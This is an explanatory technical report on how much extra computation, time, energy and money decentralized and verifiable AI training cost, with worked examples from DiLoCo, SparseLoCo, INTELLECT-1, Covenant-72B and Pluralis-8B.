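# The overhead cost of decentralized and verifiable AI training and inference

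## What overhead means and what it is measured against

Decentralized AI means training or running an AI model on machines in many places, often with many owners, instead of in one company's data center. Verifiable AI means supplying evidence with a model or its output so that someone who does not trust the operator can check that the stated computation took place. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research have trained language models with billions of parameters over ordinary internet connections. Large AI companies have begun to spread training across several of their own data centers because they lack enough electricity at any single site. Decentralization and verification each generally add overhead compared with doing the same work in one trusted data center. The amount depends on the method, how much proof the person checking requires, and the baseline used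 for comparison.

### Training, inference and the counting of FLOP

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps. In the forward pass, the machine runs example text through the model and measures the error in its predictions, called the loss. In the backward pass, it works back through the model's layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Together, these numbers form the gradient. Each step averages the gradients over a large group of examples, called a batch, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek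 v3 took roughly 235,000 such steps.

Inference means running a trained model, and it needs only the forward pass. The model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces its answer one token at a time (generation), with another forward pass for each new token.

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures speed. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in *Lecture 18*, of a University of Washington course, count the operations for one parameter and one token. The forward pass multiplies an input by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass calculates two derivatives, one for the parameter and one for the value that arrived from the layer below, at two operations each. With P parameters and D training tokens, this gives

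training FLOP ≈ 6 × P × D

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × P per token.

Meta's Llama model of 2023, with 65.2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore needed about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the ratio of attention computation to the rest at about T/8D, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D here is the width of the model's layers. At a width of 8,000, attention equals the rest only at around 64,000 tokens, so the rule is safe for most training but poor for very long documents. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, P should count only the active parameters, the ones a given token uses. This distinction matters more for scattered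 machines than for a single cluster, because computation grows with the active parameters, while the data that machines must exchange to stay in agreement grows with all parameters.

EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the computation for a training run, in FLOP, as the combined speed of the hardware multiplied by the training time. That speed is what the chips actually achieve, which is well below the figure on the data sheet. FLOP counts are even less reliable for estimating inference time. Generation spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so two systems with equal FLOP counts can differ widely in speed.

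Regulators also count FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, describes two ways of measuring the total. One uses the chips and their running time, and the other uses the model's parameters in a formula like the one above. The two can give different totals when a network discards some of its work, because hardware records include that work and the formula omits it if D counts only the tokens that shaped the final model.

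### Copying the model or splitting it

No single chip can hold a large model in training. Farhadi and Pratt calculate that training the Llama model takes 130 gigabytes of memory for the parameters, 130 for the gradients, and up to 780 for the extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. The total of about one terabyte would fill thirteen of the 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs) common at the time, not counting the intermediate results of the forward pass.

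In data parallelism, each machine, or group of machines acting as one, holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The machines then average their gradients so that every copy takes the same step. Standard data parallelism does this exchange at every step, and the amount of data exchanged is proportional to the size of the model. Variants such as DiLoCo let each copy take many steps between exchanges.

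Model parallelism splits the model. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips, which must exchange results after every layer in both passes. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers, and each chip passes its results to the next. It requires less frequent communication, but chips sit idle while they wait for their turn. Large training runs combine all of these methods, usually splitting the model within a building, where connections are fast, and copying it between buildings. In a volunteer network, the choice also affects who can join, because copying requires every participant to have room for the whole model. Splitting lets smaller machines join but requires more frequent communication.

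### Where the machines are, and who doubts whom

People use "decentralized" for two different arrangements, called multi-site training and internet training here. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, sort training runs by the number of parties and the number of locations. xAI's Grok 3 had one owner and one location. In multi-site training, which they call "distributed", one owner uses several data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In internet training, which they call "decentralised", many contributors train a model from many places, as they did for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters. The fourth combination, many parties pooling chips in a single location, remains hypothetical.

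Multi-site and internet training share some algorithms but differ greatly in bandwidth and trust. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. Each link carries 6 petabits per second, a hundred million times the roughly 60 megabits per second that a typical home connection uploads. The owner of the 23 sites also has no reason to suspect its own machines of returning falsified results, while participants in a permissionless internet network, which anyone can join, have good reason to suspect each other's.

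Verification is a separate question from decentralization, which concerns where the machines are and who owns them. Verification concerns which parties distrust each other and what evidence would satisfy them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey of work connecting AI and cryptography, points out that secure processors and cryptographic proofs work equally well in centralized and decentralized systems. A customer of one large company may suspect that it answers with a cheaper model than the one advertised, and may want proof even if all the company's machines are in one place. In the 23-site run, by contrast, the machines were scattered but nobody needed proof. An estimate that attributes the full overhead of verification to decentralization, or the reverse, is therefore misleading about either one alone.

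### The overhead factor

The overhead factor is the amount of a resource that the decentralized or verified system uses, divided by the amount a stated baseline needs for the same result. A factor of 1 means no overhead, and a factor of 2 means the system uses twice as much. To interpret the factor, a reader needs to know the resource, the baseline, and what counts as the same result. For training, the same result should mean a model of equal quality, because two runs that process the same number of tokens can produce one model that is weaker than the other and needs more computation to catch up.

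Centralized training, the baseline, also falls short of ideal efficiency. Farhadi and Pratt calculate that the Llama model should have taken 380,555 GPU-hours and cost about $1.5 million, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and $4 per hour for each GPU. It took 1,022,362 GPU-hours, or about $4 million, partly because of communication and idle chips. Comparing a decentralized run with the ideal figure therefore includes a 2.7-fold inefficiency that also occurs in centralized training.

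Even for a single system, the overhead depends on which resource is measured. Epoch AI's 23-site run synchronizes after every batch, so it performs the same training arithmetic as a single campus and has a computation factor of 1. It takes at most 5 percent longer. The network costs about $410 million, which adds less than 1 percent to Epoch AI's estimate for building the data centers. That percentage excludes the cost of occupying about $150 billion worth of servers for the extra time.

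The answers differ more for training over the internet. A hypothetical network has eight peers, each of which is one participant's machine or group of machines. It needs 1.5 times the computation for equal quality, which is how Epoch AI interprets experiments that went from one peer to eight. The peers stop for 7 minutes to synchronize after every 38 minutes of work, as in INTELLECT-1, and rent out their chips at 60 percent below a large cloud provider's price. That discount is within the 50 to 70 percent savings that Theta Network, a marketplace for such chips, advertised in late 2025. The baseline is a cluster with the same number of equally fast chips and no such pauses.

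| Resource | Further assumption | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | None | 1.50 |
| Elapsed time | None | 1.78 |
| Energy | A waiting chip draws 30% of full power; network equipment ignored | 1.58 |
| Money, against cloud prices | Rental at 40% of the cloud price | 0.71 |
| Money, against a company that owns its chips | The owner's cost is half the cloud price | 1.42 |

The same network is therefore 78 percent slower than its rival and 29 percent cheaper, or 42 percent more expensive if the rival owns its hardware. These inputs come from different systems, so the table illustrates the method and does not describe a real network. Allen and colleagues warn that advertised prices per GPU-hour can mislead, and recommend measuring training progress or tokens per dollar instead. They also observe that decentralized projects typically do not report their total costs, so outsiders have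 to estimate the overhead factor from separate figures.

Energy should be measured separately from time because one can rise while the other falls. *PowerScale* (2026), a study of training across distant data centers, divides the energy of each training round into computation, communication and idling. Rearranging the sites doesn't change the computation energy. Communication and idling energy grow with the number of sites, and beyond a critical number, each additional site still shortens the run but makes it less energy-efficient.

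### Costs that multiply and costs that add

Overheads multiply when each applies to all the work the system performs, including wasted work. If a network needs 1.5 times the computation because its copies of the model diverge, and then discards 20 percent of all contributions as late or suspect, it must perform 1.5 ÷ 0.8 = 1.875 times the baseline's work. If checkers also repeat a tenth of all work, including the discarded contributions, the total rises to 1.875 × 1.1, or about 2.06 times the baseline.

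A cost adds when the system pays it once for a finished result, however inefficiently the machines reached it. A proof made afterwards that one answer came from one particular model is of this kind. Its price depends on the size of the computation it covers, and the hours that machines spent waiting on a slow connection do not enter into it. With *m* for the product of the multiplying factors and *v* for the cost of the proof as a share of the baseline,

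overhead factor = *m* + *v*.

If *v* is 0.1, the total for the network above is 1.975, and most of the possible savings would come from better networking. If *v* is 100, the total is about 102, and perfecting the network would save less than 1 percent. If a proof of training has to cover every step the network took, extra steps also increase *v*. A proof made afterwards adds to elapsed time only for those who wait for it before acting.

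### Four kinds of assurance

Before anyone can check a claim about some data, the operator has to fix which data the claim refers to. Operators do this with a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data. A company might publish a commitment to its model's weights in January. If it swaps the weights in March, the new weights won't match the fingerprint. The fingerprint need not reveal the weights, but it also doesn't prove that the company used them to answer any given question. Checking that takes one of four kinds of assurance.

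- Exact cryptographic assurance rests on a mathematical proof that a false claim could pass only with negligible probability.
- Statistical assurance rests on spot checks or measurements that would probably, though not certainly, expose a substituted model or a false result.
- Economic assurance rests on deposits, rewards and penalties that make cheating unprofitable for a participant who cares about money.
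- Hardware-based assurance rests on a processor that isolates a program and signs a statement of what it ran, so the checker must trust the chip's maker and whoever can physically reach the chip.

### Steps of an estimate

The following order keeps the separate costs from running together.

1. State the baseline: the model, the quality it must reach, the cluster that would otherwise do the work, and the resource to compare.
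2. Count the baseline's FLOP with the formulas above, and convert them into chip-hours at a speed that real clusters achieve.
3. Estimate how long the scattered machines wait for one another. For training this lowers utilization, the share of time that a machine spends on useful computation; for inference it delays each token.
4. For training, estimate the extra computation needed to make up for infrequent synchronization.
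5. Decide who doubts whom. If participants may be dishonest, allow for the work that the network will duplicate or discard.
6. Choose a kind of assurance strong enough for that doubt, and work out whether its cost multiplies or adds.
7. Multiply the first group of factors, add the second, and convert the total into time, energy and money at the prices that each side really pays.

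## Estimating the time lost to slow connections in training

Epoch AI calculates what exchanging gradients at every step, as standard data parallelism does, would mean for DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, over a home connection of 60 megabits per second:

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per step

The factor of 2 accounts for each peer both sending its gradients and receiving the result. Over the model's roughly 235,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. The same formula gives the largest model that a connection can support. If each exchange can take up to ten minutes, the limit at 60 megabits per second is about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek v3.

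In practice, peers can reduce the time lost in this calculation by exchanging updates less often, using fewer bits for each parameter, sending only some of the parameters, or continuing to compute during the exchange.

### Fewer exchanges

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, lets each peer train alone for a while before synchronizing with the others. One round goes as follows.

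1. All peers start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each peer trains its own copy on its own data for H ordinary steps, called inner steps.
3. Each peer subtracts its new parameters from θ. The difference is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The peers average their pseudo-gradients. Call the average Δ.
5. Every peer applies the average to θ in an outer step, so that all copies agree again.

The outer step uses momentum, a decaying sum of earlier updates that keeps the model moving in directions that recur from round to round. With m for the momentum, β for the fraction of it that carries over, and α for the step size,

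m ← β × m + Δ

θ ← θ − α × (Δ + β × m)

A pseudo-gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, so exchanging one only every H inner steps cuts the traffic by a factor of H. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo could use up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, 500 inner steps would reduce 5,000 years of communication to about 10. However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the loss of quality grows with the number of peers.

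### Smaller exchanges

The simplest way to shrink an update is to round its numbers, which is called quantization. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits per parameter, and later work used 4. With 500 inner steps and 4 bits, communication in the DeepSeek example would take about 16 months.

Peers can save much more by leaving out most of the update. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, describe a method called SparseLoCo, in which each peer sends only the largest entries of its pseudo-gradient and saves the rest for later. For peer r, with pseudo-gradient Δᵣ and a buffer eᵣ of unsent changes, one round is

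uᵣ = β × eᵣ + Δᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(uᵣ))

eᵣ ← uᵣ − sᵣ

θ ← θ − α × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_R) ÷ R

Top-k keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. Q rounds the surviving values to 2 bits, and R is the number of peers. The buffer is known as error feedback. Suppose that one parameter changes by 0.2 in every round, that an entry must reach 0.5 to be among the largest, and that β is 0.95. The total is 0.2 in the first round and 0.39 in the second, so the peer sends nothing for this parameter in either round. In the third round the total reaches 0.57, and the peer sends it. Small but persistent changes therefore reach the shared model after a short delay.

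SparseLoCo has no separate outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues first tried adding Top-k to ordinary DiLoCo and got poor results. They suspect the momentum kept amplifying the few large entries that Top-k kept. They found that the error-feedback buffer, which also accumulates past changes, has much the same effect as momentum.

A sparse update must also include the position of each entry. SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096, so a position within a block takes 12 bits. In the settings used for Covenant-72B, the largest internet run described below, each peer sends 64 entries per block. Each entry takes 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position, so a block takes 896 bits. Sending the full block at 32 bits per parameter would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as much. Positions make up most of the remaining traffic, so rounding the values further would save little.

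Sarfi and colleagues compared several methods on a model with 512 million parameters, eight peers and 10 billion training tokens. The table shows the total time one peer would spend uploading at 60 megabits per second, calculated from each method's message size. DeMo, a method from Nous Research, sends a small compressed update at every step.

| Method | Size of one update | Number of exchanges | Total upload time |
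|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 3.8 days |
| DiLoCo, 15 inner steps | 512 MB | 163 | 3.1 hours |
| DeMo | 10 MB | 2,445 | 54 minutes |
| SparseLoCo, 15 inner steps | 17 MB | 163 | 6 minutes |

SparseLoCo finished with almost the same loss as standard training, 2.70 against 2.69. The compression itself added only 0.03 percent to the computation.

Sparse updates reduce downloads less than uploads. When peers exchange full updates, they can add them up while passing them around a ring, and each connection carries about twice the size of one update however many peers take part. Sparse updates are harder to combine because each peer selects different entries. In Covenant-72B, every peer downloads every other peer's update, so the download grows with the number of peers. With 20 peers, it is about a quarter of what an 8-bit ring exchange of full updates would require.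 With about 73 peers, the two would be equal.

Peers can get around this by exchanging updates with a few neighbors instead of with everyone, a method called gossip. *SPICE* (2026) combines gossip with sparse exchanges and error feedback. On slow connections, sending fewer entries to more neighbors produced better models than sending more entries to fewer neighbors.

### Exchanging in the background

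In DiLoCo, chips sit idle while the peers synchronize. Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2025) divides the parameters into groups and synchronizes one group at a time while training continues. A round then takes as long as the computation or the communication, whichever is longer, rather than the sum of the two. Epoch AI estimates that this schedule, infrequent synchronization and 4-bit updates together reduce the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100.

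Background exchange also allows larger models. By Epoch AI's figures, INTELLECT-1's 7-minute exchange could take about five times as long without delaying training if it ran during the 38 minutes of computation. The model could grow by less than a factor of five, however, because developers train larger models on larger clusters, which finish each round of computation sooner. Epoch AI estimates that making the model n times as large multiplies communication time by n and divides computation time by n^0.7. The two times become equal when the model is about 2.7 times as large.

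Sarfi and colleagues tested the same schedule with SparseLoCo on a one-billion-parameter model, splitting the parameters into three groups. The largest transfer fell from 35 to 11.7 megabytes, and the final loss did not change. The total data sent stayed the same, so the method helps with idle chips and short bursts of traffic but not with a connection that is too slow on average.

### Utilization in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

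For systems that stop to synchronize,

utilization = compute time ÷ (compute time + communication time)

and the overhead factor for elapsed time is 1 divided by the utilization.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. It used up to 14 peers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which synchronized every 100 steps. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each round of this run took 38 minutes of computation and, when the network was at its largest, an average of 8.3 minutes of communication. Utilization was therefore about 82 percent, and the run took 1.22 times as long as it would have without pauses for communication. The timing is plausible, since sending 10 billion 8-bit numbers around a ring in 8.3 minutes requires a connection of about 320 megabits per second. Utilization would have fallen to 58 percent if the peers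 had synchronized every 30 steps, as Covenant-72B's peers did.

Covenant AI and its collaborators trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the 6 × P × D rule, this took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The run was permissionless and operated on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards participants for contributing computing power. A scoring system called Gauntlet decided whose updates to include. Each peer was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, with the parameters, gradients and optimizer data split among them. At least 70 different peers contributed during the run. The network accepted up to 20 updates per round and averaged 16.9.

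Peers exchanged updates through an online storage service instead of connecting to each other directly. Each one uploaded its compressed update, and all the others then downloaded the updates that the scoring system had selected. This arrangement suits home and office connections, which often block incoming traffic, and it lets peers upload at slightly different times. Participation was lower than planned, so the developers had to extend the training schedule partway through to reach the intended number of tokens.

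Each round had a fixed 20-minute window for computation. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds on average, with no peer exceeding 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads. Utilization was therefore 94.5 percent and the time factor was 1.06, for a model seven times as large as INTELLECT-1.

### Checking the 70 seconds

The reported communication time is too short for the reported connection speeds. At 146-fold compression, one update is 15.9 gigabits, or about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes 145 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole communication phase. Each peer must then download 19 updates, about 38 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second.

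Three possible explanations do not account for the difference. Encoding the positions perfectly would reduce each from 12 bits to 7.36, but the upload would still take 97 seconds. With the average of 16.9 contributing peers instead of 20, the downloads would still take more than eight minutes. The transfers also cannot have run during the computation, because Lidin and colleagues count all time outside the 20-minute window as communication.

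Sarfi and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the Covenant-72B paper, report 70 seconds as the average in test measurements with a 70-billion-parameter model and 20 peers. The figure in the Covenant-72B paper probably comes from this test and not from the live run. That does not explain the mismatch, because the test machine never went above 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, so the transfers should have taken even longer than calculated here. A smaller test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 peers shows the same mismatch. Its reported communication time is 12 seconds, while the same arithmetic gives 16 seconds for the upload and 49 for the downloads.

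A confusion between megabits and megabytes would explain most of the discrepancy. At 110 *megabytes* per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, the large model would need 18 seconds to upload and 76 to download, and the small model would need 2 and 6. This is a guess, because both papers give the speeds in megabits, but neither offers another explanation. Whatever the cause, downloading 38 gigabytes within 70 seconds takes a connection of more than 4 gigabits per second, which is common in data centers but rare in homes.

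| Run | Computation per round | Communication per round | Utilization | Time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 38 min | 8.3 min | 82% | 1.22 |
| Covenant-72B, as reported | 20 min | 70 s | 94.5% | 1.06 |
| Covenant-72B, calculated from the stated speeds | 20 min | 12.5 min | 62% | 1.62 |

For a similar run, the factor of 1.06 is a reasonable estimate only if peers have multi-gigabit connections. For peers limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, 1.62 is safer.

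Another difficulty is that the utilization formula counts the whole 20-minute window as computation, even if the chips ran slowly or were idle until the window ended. Each peer processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, which takes 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. In a simulation of training on the same hardware, Sarfi and colleagues assume that B200 chips reach 40 percent of a peak speed of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Eight chips at that rate would finish the round's work in 6 minutes. However, Nvidia quotes this peak for a special format that ordinary training does not use. With a more realistic peak of half that speed, the work would take 12 minutes. A high utilization therefore shows that the pauses were short, but not how efficiently the peers worked between them.

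### How good the resulting model was

Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The scores are percentages of correct answers on multiple-choice tests of science questions (ARC), common sense (PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande), elementary science facts (OpenBookQA) and academic knowledge (MMLU).

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
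|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B was trained with less computation than K2 or LLaMA-2-70B, and it beats K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. It is a large improvement over earlier models trained over the internet, such as INTELLECT-1, which scored 32.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25.

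The comparison with data-center training is much weaker evidence. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a great deal about choosing training data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data, training recipe and the way they divide text into tokens. The choice of data can change the ranking on MMLU. Covenant-72B scored 62.5, below both rivals, before the last 14 billion tokens of training, which came from a selected mixture of instructions, code, mathematics and other text. That final 1.3 percent of the training data raised it above them. The table shows that internet training can produce a working model of this size. To measure how much the network reduced quality, someone would have to train the same model on the same data in one data center, which Sarfi and colleagues say would be too expensive.

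### Splitting the model across peers

All the methods above require every peer to hold a complete copy of the model. By the count in the previous section, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a peer would need over a terabyte for Covenant-72B and more than ten for DeepSeek v3. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the rent for the eight B200 chips that Covenant-72B expected of each peer at about $50 per hour, so few could afford to join even though anyone was allowed to.

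Pipeline parallelism avoids this, since each peer holds only a few layers. But the peers have to pass intermediate results, called activations, forward and gradients back for every piece of text, and a slow connection can leave the chips waiting. SWARM, which Max Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, relies on the fact that this problem becomes easier as models grow. For each token, a layer of width d passes on d numbers, which it computes by multiplying its input by matrices with a number of entries proportional to d². Doubling the width therefore doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so the chips do twice as much work for each number sent. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* reports that SWARM-style methods trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters over connections of 200 megabits per second at about half the normal speed.

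The traffic is still heavy for larger models. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters and a width of 5,120. A 4,096-token text produces 671 megabits of activations at every boundary between peers. Sending them at 200 megabits per second would take more than three seconds, while the layers need only about 0.3 seconds to process the text.

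Pluralis's solution, first published as Protocol Models, changes the model. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output to a running total that passes through the network. In an ordinary model, that output can vary along 5,120 independent directions. Pluralis restricts every layer to the same 51, so a peer can send 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the next peer can reconstruct the activations exactly. This cuts traffic by a factor of 100 and transfer time to about 0.03 seconds per text. The restriction also gives the layers less freedom, reducing the trainable parameters from about 12 billion to 8.6 billion for a model of this shape. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions an earlier public run of this kind in 2025, with 7.5 billion parameters.

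Each group of layers in Pluralis-8B also exists in several copies on different machines that have to stay in agreement. Every 20 steps, the copies average a different 5 percent of their parameters, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. The averaging runs in the background and can take up to five steps. Each machine has continued training by the time the result arrives, and overwriting its parameters with the average would erase that progress. It therefore adds only the difference between the average and the values it sent.

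The run lasted 40 days, from May to June 2026, and processed 500 billion tokens. It used 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, and a set of machines that Pluralis operated. In the middle layers, where the contributors worked, a typical piece of text took 139 milliseconds to transfer and 276 milliseconds to compute. Transfer and computing happen at the same time, so most of the transfer should have added no time. But for fast chips with slow connections, waiting took longer than computing. The chips in the middle layers were busy only 42 to 50 percent of the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare machines there in case contributors left.

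Avraham and colleagues measure efficiency as tokens per second divided by the combined peak speed of all chips. By this measure, the network reached 63 percent of the efficiency of a similar model on a cluster of H100s, so it needed about 1.6 times the chip capacity for the same throughput. Slow connections caused only part of this difference. The spare machines and some differences between the two models also contributed. However, the network had advantages that a fully open one would lack. Pluralis ran the first and last layers on its own well-connected machines, which provided about 30 percent of the total capacity. Contributors needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds, and their median download speed was 703 megabits per second. Most were much better connected than the home user in the 5,000-year calculation.

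Above the minimum speed, extra bandwidth made no difference to throughput. Delay, or latency, and the type of chip mattered more. Each piece of text returns to a coordinating program between groups of layers, so every additional group adds a round trip. Avraham and colleagues expect larger models to make delays easier to hide, because each peer has more to compute per trip. This holds if the layers grow wider or each peer takes on more of them. If a larger model is instead spread over more peers, the extra trips cancel some of the benefit.

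### Larger models since Covenant-72B

Developers have announced internet training runs with more parameters than Covenant-72B, but these counts can mislead because not every announced run has produced a finished model. 0G, a blockchain company, advertises a method called DiLoCoX that it says works at 107 billion parameters with 357 times less communication than standard gradient averaging. This was a demonstration of a training framework in June 2025, and 0G contrasts it with Covenant-72B's finished, downloadable model. BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan, as of April 2026, to train a model more than ten times the size of Covenant-72B on the same part of the Bittensor network.

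Macrocosmos split its 100-billion-parameter model, Orion-100B, into 16 parts and trained three copies of each on 48 single A100 chips in five American data centers. The company intended the run only to test the system, and stopped it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. By the 6 × P × D rule, the run used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a seven-hundredth of the computation in Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B, which ran for 40 days, used about a sixteenth as much as Covenant-72B.

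The Orion test is still useful for estimating overhead, because it separates the time spent synchronizing from the time spent waiting for activations. The system trained for 100.2 minutes at a time and then synchronized for 22.2, which gives a utilization of 82 percent, the same as INTELLECT-1. But Cruz reports that during the training periods, the scattered chips ran at only about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place, because they also had to wait for each other's activations. If the 65 percent excludes the synchronization pauses, as Cruz's description suggests, the system ran at 53 percent of data-center speed overall, so training took about 1.9 times as long. Cruz calculates that synchronizing a tenth as often would raise utilization to 97.8 percent. Overall speed would then be about 64 percent of data-center speed, because the chips would still wait for activations at every step.

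## Estimating the compute lost to infrequent synchronization

Synchronizing a tenth as often would keep Orion-100B's chips busier, but the copies of the model would train separately for ten times as long between synchronizations, so each step would improve the shared model less. A network whose chips never wait can therefore still need more computation than a data center to produce an equally good model. The compute-equivalent loss is the ratio between these two amounts of computation. "Loss" here means waste, not the prediction error that training minimizes.

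### Why copies drift apart

DiLoCo's copies train on different text, so their parameters differ after one step, and each copy calculates its next gradient from different parameters. These differences build up until the next synchronization, and the average of the copies differs from the model that synchronizing after every step would have produced.

Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, point out that a gap between DiLoCo and standard training can appear after a single step, even when the copies of the model start from the same parameters and draw on the same kind of data. The gap comes from the inner optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a step. AdamW, the usual choice, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If AdamW ignored earlier gradients, only the sign of the current gradient would matter. If two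 copies then calculated gradients of 3 and −1 for the same parameter, standard training would average them to 1 and take a full step. In DiLoCo, each copy would take a full step in its own direction, and the two steps would cancel when averaged. AdamW's use of earlier gradients reduces this effect, but averaging before the optimizer acts still gives a different result from averaging afterwards.

Belilovsky and colleagues split the resulting error into two parts. In any direction q among the model's parameters,

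expected squared error = (q · b)² + α² × qᵀCq

The term b is the difference between the average update that the copies tend to produce and the one that standard training would produce. C describes the random noise in the averaged update, and α is an adjustment to the step size. Noise matters because developers usually keep the total batch constant, so with eight copies, each gradient is computed from an eighth of the batch and is noisier.

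Averaging the copies would remove exactly this extra noise if each round were a single step of plain gradient descent, but it does not over a longer round. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of DiLoCo with plain gradient descent and shows that several copies generate more noise than one at the same total batch size and learning rates. In the same analysis, adding copies always helps if each new copy has its own full batch, but the total batch then grows with the number of copies.

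### Converting a worse model into extra computation

A scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, relates a model's final loss to its size or training computation. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, fitted one to standard training at Google:

L ≈ 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

L is the loss on text that the model has not seen, and N is the number of parameters. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so its computation was 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Loss therefore falls with computation raised to the power 0.0953 ÷ 2, which gives

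compute-equivalent loss = (L with copies ÷ L of standard training)^(2 ÷ 0.0953)

The exponent is about 21, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in computation. Making up for a 1 percent higher loss takes about 23 percent more computation.

Infrequent synchronization could waste more compute than the formula estimates. The formula assumes that the developer catches up by enlarging the model and its training data together. Using 1.5 times the compute then means training a model with 22 percent more parameters, which also increases the compute needed for every later answer. A developer who keeps the model at its original size has to train it for longer than the formula suggests. The loss may also fall more slowly for larger models than the fitted law predicts, as it did in standard training between 4 and 10 billion parameters. At that slope, making up a 1 percent difference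 in loss would take about 34 percent more compute.

### Measurements with up to eight copies

Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using standard training and DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight copies. The copies used AdamW and synchronized every 30 steps. The researchers tuned the learning rates and batch size for every combination. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than in standard training. The last column applies the formula above to the result for eight copies.

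| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies | Compute-equivalent loss, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.23 |
| 90M | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% | 1.90 |
| 180M | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.62 |
| 335M | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 1.53 |
| 550M | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.42 |
| 1.3B | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 1.32 |
| 2.4B | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model grows, though it may not keep shrinking. Charles and colleagues also trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller runs instead of a new search. With two copies, both models had a loss almost 0.2 percent lower than with standard training. With four copies, the loss was 0.27 percent higher at 4 billion parameters and 0.29 percent higher at 10 billion, about the same as at 2.4 billion. (The paper prints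 0.18 percent for the 4-billion model, but the losses beside it, 2.230 and 2.224, give 0.27.) Measured in compute, the penalty for four copies was about 6 percent at all three sizes. They did not train the two largest models with eight copies.

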